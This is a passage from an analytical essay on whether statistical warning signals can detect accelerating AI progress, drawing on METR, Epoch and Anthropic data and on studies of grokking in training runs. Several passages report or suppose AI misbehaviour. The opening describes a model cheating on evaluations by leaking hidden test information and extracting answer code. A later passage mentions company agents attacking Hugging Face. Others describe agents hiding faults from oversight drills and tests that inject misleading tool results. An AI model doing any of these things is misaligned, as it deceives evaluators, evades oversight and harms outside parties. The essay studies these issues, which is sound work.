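METR's June measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large these problems can become. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas METR's January estimates rise only fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5.

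A fixed set of tasks would still give an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

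If difficulty rises a third as fast with each doubling inside that range, the same difference in ability appears as three times as many doublings, and the variance is nine times as large. METR's estimates for leading models passed through most of that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a later fall in variance could come entirely from the scale. This effect of the scale could also hide a real rise in variance.

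Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should make it easier to measure the best models. But adding them changes the test again, and open-ended work may depend on different abilities from the software tasks that dominated the earlier sets.

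Epoch's index also changes. Epoch estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so new results can move old scores. GPT-6 Astra had a score of 167 in September 2026, but Lee later put it at 166, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A one-point revision is small for most purposes, but it is half the gap between these two models.

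*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the index's statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. This helps when comparing two models, but calculating a warning indicator would require recalculating the whole history with one method, because a record assembled from different editions could show changes that came from the revisions.

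A single index can also hide what happens to individual abilities. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, compared with Fable 5.1's 167 on software engineering. If only one ability fluctuated unusually, averaging it with the others would dilute the signal, as a stable component did in the mixed measurements described earlier.

### Re-running old models

Running every old model on each new test would remove the differences between tests. METR did this for 14 models, but some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Even if every model could be run, GPT-4 may score near zero on a test hard enough for GPT-6 Astra, and Astra may get nearly full marks on a test easy enough for GPT-4.

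Old models are probably more useful as a check on the tests. If the model hasn't changed and its score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the testing has changed. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with its old and new software and measured horizons of 9.2 minutes with the old and 6.0 with the new. The confidence intervals overlapped, but a task-by-task comparison showed that the model did significantly better with the old software. Regular checks like this would make measurements more consistent across the record, although each point would still be a different system.

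### Testing one model many times

Testers can run a fixed model as many times as their budget allows. METR runs a model six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. Repeated testing solves the problems of sparse data and irregular releases, because the model stays the same and the tester controls the timing.

But each run of the test starts afresh, so a mistake in one has no effect on the next. The autocorrelation between runs should therefore be about zero however close the model is to any threshold, and repeating the test thousands of times would only make the estimate of it more precise.

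Variance between runs is also misleading. If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p). As successive models improve from a 10% success rate to 50%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, then falls as they approach 100%. The rise would occur on any test that models gradually learn to pass, with or without a tipping point.

A single long run is more promising, because an AI agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. An agent that reads a false instruction at step 40 may still be following it at step 60. Its normal work on the task could serve as the resting state, and a departure from the task as the disturbance. The amount of material the agent must track could be the slowly changing condition. Such measurements could meet most of the theory's statistical requirements, but evidence that agents fail by losing stability is missing. An agent could also get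 gradually worse or make one large mistake.

### Disturbing the system on purpose

Testers can deliberately disturb an agent with a misleading file or tool result, rather than wait for it to go off course. They can then count how many steps it takes to return to its task, and repeat the test as more material accumulates. They can also run comparison copies without the disturbance, and easily replace any copy that fails.

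This test measures recovery directly and meets the requirement for one system under controlled conditions, but the result may not apply outside the test. A capable model might recognise that a disturbance is artificial and respond differently, and a company may change a deployed model or its instructions between tests. Slower recovery in one agent would also be weak evidence that the next model will suddenly become more capable.

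A company could test human oversight in the same way by planting harmless faults in a deployed system at random times and recording how long its staff take to find and correct them. If the standard deviation of correction times is about equal to their average, around 33 drills before a change and 33 after it would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the average. At one drill a week, this would take about 15 months. Drills are far more practical than waiting for ordinary fluctuations, and a doubling would deserve attention even if slowing-down theory did not apply.

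Drills measure how people respond to planted faults. If an AI system hides its behaviour, staff may correct every planted fault quickly and still miss a real one. Researchers also have to show that slower correction leads to a tipping point, because oversight could get steadily worse without reaching one.

### Counting incidents

Counts of AI incidents are attractive because they can rise and fall, and anyone can group them by week. They also track one continuing system of AI models, users and safeguards, instead of starting again with each release. But they include only the incidents that people notice and report.

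Suppose ten incidents happen in an average week, independently of one another, and people report 20% of them, so the average count is two. If reporting improves to 60%, the average rises to six and the variance also triples, because the variance of such counts equals their average. An analyst can correct for this by dividing the variance by the average, but that correction fails when reporting comes in waves, for example after a well-publicised accident. Such waves would also raise the autocorrelation, much as waves of rubella hid the signal in the measles simulations.

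The effort put into finding incidents can change quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented work on safety and alignment at the company increased by 77% between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. Much of this work may have nothing to do with finding incidents, but even a small part of it could lead staff to notice problems they would previously have missed. An incident count is usable only with a record of how hard people were looking and a fairly stable population of models and users.

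### Data inside the companies

OpenAI's own research tasks provide a more regular series than public releases. The company estimates that in March 2026 agents completed 23% of tasks requiring two to four hours of human work, and that in October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from real work and, unlike a list of records, can fall as well as rise. The company could presumably calculate them for shorter periods than a month.

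AI agents' success rates are still climbing instead of fluctuating around a resting level, and both the models and the tasks change. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a tenth of all tasks shifted from writing that code to monitoring training runs, overall success would rise by 5.4 percentage points with no improvement in the agents. Researchers might also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hide an improvement.

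In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method between its September and November reports. He also estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR horizons estimated from Epoch scores are 33 times as long. Part of the gap is probably because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than experienced staff. Because the levels differ so much, we can't assume that a fluctuation in one series would appear in the other.

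OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models, which measures how poorly a model predicts text and is lower for better models. Measuring perplexity doesn't require testers to keep finding longer tasks. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only the first stage of training, and that models that divide text into different units are hard to compare. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity, although later training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. Each finished model still provides only one number, compared with the thousands of readings available during a single training run.

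Companies may hold better data than they publish. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators had unusually extensive access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outside researchers can't use the redacted evidence to test a warning signal or count its false alarms.

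## Can the record show that progress has changed pace?

The record of AI models may be able to show that progress has sped up, although it can't show critical slowing down. When the pace rises, each new model tends to land further above the old trend than the one before, so the evidence accumulates. The slower recovery in critical slowing down affects only the pattern of scatter around the average, not the average itself, and that pattern takes far more data to measure.

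### Finding a bend with 26 models

Suppose 26 models appear evenly over 3.5 years, and their time horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling. An analyst has a reason unrelated to the scores for thinking that the pace changed halfway through, and fits a separate line to the 13 models in each half. The standard error of each slope is:

s / (√n × d)

Here s is the scatter, n is the number of models and d is the standard deviation of their release dates. Dates spread evenly over 1.75 years have a standard deviation of about 0.51 years, so each slope has a standard error of 0.27 doublings a year. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is about 0.39. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference must again be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.1 doublings a year.

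Twenty-six models would be enough to distinguish a horizon that doubles every seven months from one that doubles every four, but they are far too few to reveal a rise in autocorrelation.

Waiting also improves the estimate of a slope more than the estimate of an autocorrelation. If the record becomes twice as long and models keep arriving at the same rate, both n and d double, so the error of the slope falls by a factor of 2.8 and the error of the autocorrelation by a factor of only 1.4.

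The example optimistically treats the models as independent. If neighbouring models' deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5, for instance because they share a training method, the error grows by a factor of about 1.7. The smallest change the analyst could reliably detect would then be about 1.9 doublings a year.

### Choosing the date afterwards

Analysts usually test for a bend in the trend because they have already seen one. They try every date and keep the one where the slopes before and after it differ most, which makes a large difference more likely to arise by chance.

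The econometrician Donald Andrews published tables in 1993 that correct for this search. In the simplest case, where the analyst looks for a change in an average somewhere in the middle 70% of a long record, the threshold rises from about two standard errors to about three. An analyst who searched but kept the threshold at two would find a false break in roughly a third of unchanged records, not 5%. Testing for a change of slope requires a separate table or a simulation. In a simulation, the analyst generates thousands of records with no bend, searches each one, and sets the threshold at the level that only 5% of them exceed. If the threshold for the 26 models were three standard errors, the smallest reliably detectable change would rise from 1.1 to about 1.5 doublings a year.

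Models released later provide a separate check. The analyst writes down both candidate lines in advance, then checks which one better predicts the later models. Even after a year, a single model may not be enough to distinguish the lines. In the example, a model released a year after the bend should lie 1.1 doublings above the old line, but the old line's prediction for a single model that far ahead has a standard error of about 0.7.

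In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said it was too early to call a new trend in AI's hacking ability, although it had revised its estimate of how fast that ability was growing.

### METR's three doubling times

METR's table of January 2026 gives a different doubling time for each starting date.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
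|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 7 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 300 times |

The choice of starting date therefore greatly affects forecasts. But the three fits aren't independent measurements, because they all include the models released since 2024. Either a single bend or a gradual acceleration would produce this pattern, and we can't tell from the table which happened.

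Part of the change came from the new set of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's earlier set and 131 days on the new one, which raises the pace from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year. That increase came largely from measuring the same period differently, and it is about half the smallest change the 26-model example could detect.

Even so, the idea of a faster trend has survived a reasonable test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and said the trend might have accelerated in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the evidence for this possible acceleration, to a doubling every three to five months, was only six data points. Later models could have returned to the old trend, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, noted that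 three newly evaluated models had continued the faster one. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5.

This is decent evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but not that the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Companies could increase spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep increasing it that quickly once it is a large part.

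### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its own index, estimating that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It had extended the data back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, but warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Without those scores, the earlier rate would be based on little more than a year of models.

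Epoch dated the change by fitting a line with one bend, placed where the line fit the data best. A bend always improves the fit, so adding one must carry a penalty. In a later analysis, Epoch used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra fitted quantity by the logarithm of the number of observations. If the date and the new slope count as two extra quantities, a bend in a record of 26 models must reduce the squared errors by at least 22% to be worth including.

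The date of the change is approximate. Epoch AI puts the change in its own index at April 2024 and the matching change in METR's series at October 2024, with the second smaller, at 40% instead of 90%. Epoch links both to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, so if the April date were exact, the change in Epoch's index would have come five months before its supposed cause.

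Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) relies less on any single date. It tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, on four measures of ability: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve to the early models, measured how well it predicted those released over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, including one that stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

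On three of the four measures, two separate trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which Epoch suggests may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

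Held-out predictions are better evidence than a good fit to old data, but the decision to separate reasoning models from other models was made in hindsight, since nobody could have fitted the second line before reasoning models existed. The three measures that agree also depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models directly on the results, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one change than to independent confirmations.

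Newer models provide a cleaner check of Epoch's estimate. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025. By early September 2026, the best score should have reached about 166 at 15 points a year, or about 160 at the old rate of 8. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, while the 15-point rate would have given about 169.

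Five points is about four months of progress at the current rate, but it doesn't yet show a second change in pace. Epoch's 95% range for Gemini 3 Pro spanned about seven points, from 151.5 to 158.4, and old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index.

### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic has reason to look for such bends because its safety policy sets a threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI itself. In 2026 it began testing for this in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

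The company uses its own version of Epoch's index, AECI, which combines public and internal benchmarks. It fits one line to its models before a chosen break and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of two would meet the numerical part of the threshold. The policy also requires that the change last and that AI caused it, and the slopes can't establish either.

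The estimated acceleration up to Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, depends heavily on where the break in the trend is placed. If the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it is one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the second ratio depends almost entirely on how good Mythos Preview was.

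The next model, Opus 4.7, didn't continue the jump. It scored only 1.0 points above the old trend, within the usual scatter, while Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 above it. Opus 4.7 had no effect on Anthropic's ratio, because the calculation uses only models that set a new high. At the time, it was plausible that Mythos was just a larger model and that the underlying pace hadn't changed much.

Later models made that reading harder to defend. According to thezvi, the system cards reported a speedup of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August to October, estimated 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) when it included newer, unreleased models. Globaia gives the two slopes as about 15 and 29 points a year, with the break in October 2025.

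That interval assumes the break date and the choice of models are right. If METR chose October 2025 because the curve bends there, the interval is too narrow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis. That range is probably a better guide, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

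The new points also contain less information than the same number of independent points would. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones. Each pair may be versions of the same underlying model. dprkay concluded that a jump at Mythos with no change in slope no longer fits, but that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well.

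### Did AI cause it?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It bases this partly on ruling out another explanation, as it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the change. It also draws on interviews and surveys, in which Anthropic's staff report large gains.

Those reports are hard to convert into a pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of the whole company, a twofold overall speedup would imply severe bottlenecks elsewhere. More likely, the self-reports are inflated or cover only the tasks where AI helps most. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February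 risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Most of the other evidence is confidential. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who said the published report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redactions prevented other companies from copying whatever is driving the speedup. He also promised an analysis from Anthropic.

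Several people outside the company have a different explanation. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't speed up that year. Their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had earlier, and the change is visible in Epoch's public index. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace. nostalgebraist suggests that the second acceleration may be the first one arriving late, because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

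Naam reads the same record similarly. He accepts that Anthropic sped up, but thinks much of the gain came from catching up with the leaders, which is usually easier than moving ahead of them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can be true even if METR is right about training compute, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. Naam notes that the economists' analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI.

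METR's own figures give the catching-up explanation some support, because the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offers two interpretations. Anthropic may have been behind in 2025, which would exaggerate its later acceleration and make 1.4 closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

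The catching-up explanation is strongest for late 2025, when METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role. It weakens with time, because a company that is only catching up should slow down when it reaches the front, and the gains from a one-off improvement in training should eventually run out. Anthropic's models led Epoch's index by November 2026, so another year at 29 points would be hard to explain this way.

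Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate the change. The length of research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implies. At Google, the equivalent length was about nine minutes. These task lengths measure useful research better than a benchmark does, but five months of data from one company can't establish a trend. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable series, and slow growth at OpenAI doesn't rule out an acceleration at Anthropic.

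With this much uncertainty, deciding whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at exactly a twofold speed-up is close to arbitrary. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, a figure that no available measurement can distinguish from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

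### Exponential or faster

A doubling of the pace of progress could be a one-time step up to a new steady rate, or the start of a loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Which of these it is matters far more than whether the pace is now 1.7 or 2.1 times what it was.

The dispute began before METR's visit. AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, drew on METR's time horizons. In one version of its forecast, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many such doublings take 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then.

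The argument for such a curve is that long tasks may require few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones. A person who can manage a one-year project can often manage a two-year one, and a system that handled every task people can do would have no finite horizon. The blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the formula produces an infinity regardless of the data. The 40 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on how good AI is today.

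The record can't show early on whether progress has changed pace. After 10 months, a steady 4-month doubling gives 2.5 doublings and the shrinking version gives 2.7, a difference well within the scatter of half a doubling between models. After 20 months the figures are 5 and 6.6, and after 30 they are 7.5 and 13. By the time the difference is obvious, most of the 40 months have passed. Epoch had the same problem with its eight curves. Several accelerating curves predicted later models about equally well, and Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate.

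A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing steadily at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten times. If one company earns 100 and grows 3.5 times a year, while another earns 10 and grows 10 times a year, their total rises 4.1 times in the first year and 4.9 times in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A curve fitted to the total would suggest growth without limit, but the total's actual growth rate levels off at ten times a year.

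The AI Futures Project has moved away from time horizons and now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people strongly disagree about how much faster than exponential the time-horizon trend should be, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. It then forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human ones. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave a date before the end of 2027. An exponential fitted to staff reports of their own speedup gave mid-2028. The full model, which includes the loop, gave a median of February 2027 using only the simulated histories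 that matched a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the median later.

A very early date depends on the recent slope being real and mostly due to AI, but not on a faster-than-exponential curve, since the straight line already gives 2027. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme, who argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a loop does. If the jump came from one larger training run and the real speedup is between 1.2 and 1.5, they expect superintelligence around 2030.

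The two accounts do make different predictions for 2027. If today's pace holds, there should be about two years of progress that year at the old rate, or around 30 points on Anthropic's index. With a loop, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress, or 60 to 75 points. Results from half a dozen good models should be enough to tell these apart, provided the benchmarks can still measure the models' abilities, since a test on which models approach full marks would hide an acceleration. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

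### Detecting a change and predicting one

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, presents its method as a way to detect rapid accelerations. Detection comes after the event, often long after. In the 26-model example, with about seven models a year, suppose the pace rises from two doublings a year to four. An analyst who already knows which date to test still needs about a year of new models for an 80% chance of finding the change. An analyst who has to search for the date needs about 15 months. A year at the new pace multiplies the horizon by 16, compared with 4 at the old one.

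A warning must come before the slope changes, so it must rely on something other than the slope. The forecasters who had modelled this most closely didn't provide such a warning. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

The share of research that AI carries out could be a leading indicator of a change in pace. Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of the work Claude did. The share that Claude led, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But the slope of Anthropic's index had already changed in October 2025, when the share must have been very small. One company's experience can't show whether AI caused that change. If AI did, it was by assisting people rather than by leading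 the work, and this indicator would have missed it. If something else did, the indicator may still be useful for an acceleration that hasn't happened yet.

The economist William Nordhaus tried to build an advance warning for the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The outcome of his model depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs such as labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.5 means that when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to other inputs, firms use 1.5% more of it relative to those inputs.

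When the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is below one, cheaper computing takes a shrinking share of total spending, and the inputs it can't replace limit growth. When the elasticity is above one, computing's share keeps rising, and growth eventually accelerates without limit. If computing starts at 5% of spending, its relative price falls by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, its share takes about 112 years to reach half. If the price falls by 30% a year, it takes about 33 years. In both cases the share rises for decades before growth accelerates sharply, so it gives a warning before a break in the growth rate appears.

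Nordhaus checked several signs that a singularity was near, including whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether a growing share of income was going to capital instead of labour. Most of the results were negative. A few measures, such as capital's share, were moving in the right direction, but too slowly for a singularity to be near. His data predate the current AI boom and cover the whole economy, where growth could stay steady for some time while progress inside a few AI companies accelerated.

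noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Garicano and Imas's finding that each unit of progress in AI research has required more resources than the last, and that new ideas in the field are probably becoming harder to find. Naam reached a similar conclusion in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimated that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

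This quantity suits a warning because it can approach a critical value while progress still looks steady. But it comes from a model whose inputs the companies mostly keep private. METR, which saw far more of those inputs, found no significant evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

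## Do warnings work inside a single training run?

Each public model adds one score to the record, but a single training run can give thousands of readings from the same network. The network processes examples in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Researchers can measure the network after any of these adjustments. They can also repeat the run from different random starting weights, change one setting at a time, and avoid hindsight selection by including runs in which the ability never appears.

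This makes training runs the fairest test of warning signals in AI, and the test takes little compute on small networks. The main difficulty is that a network's weights and errors drift throughout training, so there is no obvious resting state from which to measure recovery. Most researchers have therefore looked for signals other than critical slowing down.

### Grokking

Most of this work concerns grokking, in which a network suddenly starts solving new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small networks learning modular arithmetic. With a modulus of 97, the answer to a sum is the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, often half, and researchers test it on the rest.

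In grokking, a network soon answers every training question correctly but gets most test questions wrong. Much later, with no change to the data or settings, its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. In the addition runs of *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), this happened after about 2,900 steps. Training accuracy can't give a warning of the climb because it is already perfect.

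In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had already grokked modular addition. They found that it added numbers by treating them as rotations. When they measured this mechanism at earlier training steps, they saw that it had been growing well before test accuracy rose. The sudden jump therefore had a gradual cause. But because they found that cause by studying networks known to have grokked, the result can't show how often a similar mechanism starts to grow in a network that never generalises.

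Pascal Notsawo and colleagues looked for an earlier signal. In *Predicting grokking long before it happens* (2023), they used oscillations in the network's error early in training to predict whether it would grok, but not when.

### The order of two updates

Xu proposed a signal that doesn't require knowing the solution in advance. Take the current network and two batches of training examples, A and B. Update one copy of the network on A and then B, and another copy on B and then A. If the first update doesn't change what the second one should be, both copies end up with the same weights. If it does, they end up apart. The commutator defect measures this difference:

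D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, and ηg_A and ηg_B are the updates each batch would cause on its own. The double bars mean length. A large defect indicates that the error surface is curved, so a small move changes which direction is downhill.

Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline (the median of the first three measurements). In each of 12 arithmetic runs that grokked, it went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

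Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tried the same rule on two other tasks. SCAN involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions, and Dyck involves tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and 11 of those 12 had an alarm before grokking, a sensitivity of 92%. Xu also describes this as 11 out of 11, because lead time exists only for runs that both grokked and raised an alarm. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked. Xu lists an alarm before grokking for all 15 in the table but counts 14 in the text.

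These figures leave out false alarms, which can only occur in runs that never grokked. Xu's arithmetic study included two harder formulas, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, on which the network never learned to generalise. The defect still grew to 30–50 times its baseline, so these runs easily met the first part of the alarm rule.

Xu doesn't report the baselines needed to tell whether these runs met the alarm's second condition, a defect above the floor of 20. At 47-fold growth, the largest in this group, the defect would pass 20 from any baseline above about 0.43. Xu calls the alarm necessary but not sufficient for grokking, which suggests that at least some of these runs triggered it. Weight decay keeps pulling a network's weights towards zero during training. Networks trained without it on the easier formulas also showed comparable growth and generally failed to generalise.

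A higher cutoff would not reliably separate the two groups early in training, when a warning would be useful, because their curves overlap then. A cutoff of 100 would separate them perfectly if applied to the defect's total growth over a whole run, which was at least 513-fold in every grokking run.

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained networks on two or three kinds of arithmetic at once, and the alarm came before grokking in all 42 conditions. Again, the networks without weight decay developed much of the same curvature but never generalised. In the SCAN and Dyck study, Xu reports no false positives among six controls, but counts a control as a false positive only if it grokked. The result therefore confirms that the controls didn't grok, as intended, but doesn't show whether the alarm went off in them.

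### An alarm at step 1,000

At the lowest learning rates, which make each update smaller, the alarm went off within the first 3% to 5% of the time to grokking. Xu describes this as a 95% to 97% warning window. But an alarm can come very early and still be little help in predicting what follows.

In three Dyck runs at one learning rate, the alarm went off at step 200 every time, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The alarm times therefore couldn't be used to predict which would grok first. In three runs at a lower learning rate, the network with the earliest alarm was the last to grok.

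Xu also fitted a curve to the 11 SCAN runs and found that lead time grows as the grokking step raised to the power 1.18, with an R² of 0.99. Xu concludes that the warning improves as training slows down. However, lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so when the alarm is early, the curve mostly compares the grokking step with itself. If every alarm is instead set at step 1,000, regardless of what the network was doing, the same fit gives a power of 1.21 and an R² of more than 0.98. The close fit is therefore almost no evidence that the alarm tracks the approach to grokking.

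The alarm may partly detect memorisation. As a network fits its training data, its errors shrink, and so do the gradients g_A and g_B. The difference between the two copies shrinks in proportion to the gradients, but the formula divides it by their product, which shrinks faster. If the gradients became ten times smaller and the curvature stayed the same, the defect would rise tenfold. Curvature often falls as well, so the real effect could be smaller. Grokking by definition comes after memorisation, so an alarm that marked memorisation would precede every case of grokking. It would also go off in networks that memorise and never generalise.

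Xu's best evidence for a closer connection comes from experiments that changed the training. Grokking was delayed or prevented on all three tasks when Xu restricted updates to the few directions in which the weights had mostly been moving. Disturbances designed to raise the defect had no effect on arithmetic, but Xu reports that they roughly halved the time to grokking on Dyck. The reported 32% speed-up on SCAN is less convincing because the disturbed network grokked at about step 8,500, while undisturbed networks trained at the same learning rate in the main SCAN experiment had grokked by step 7,200.

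These interventions suggest that a network needs freedom to move in other directions before it can generalise. But networks that never generalise may also have this freedom, so the alarm could still be a poor predictor.

### Six false alarms in twelve runs

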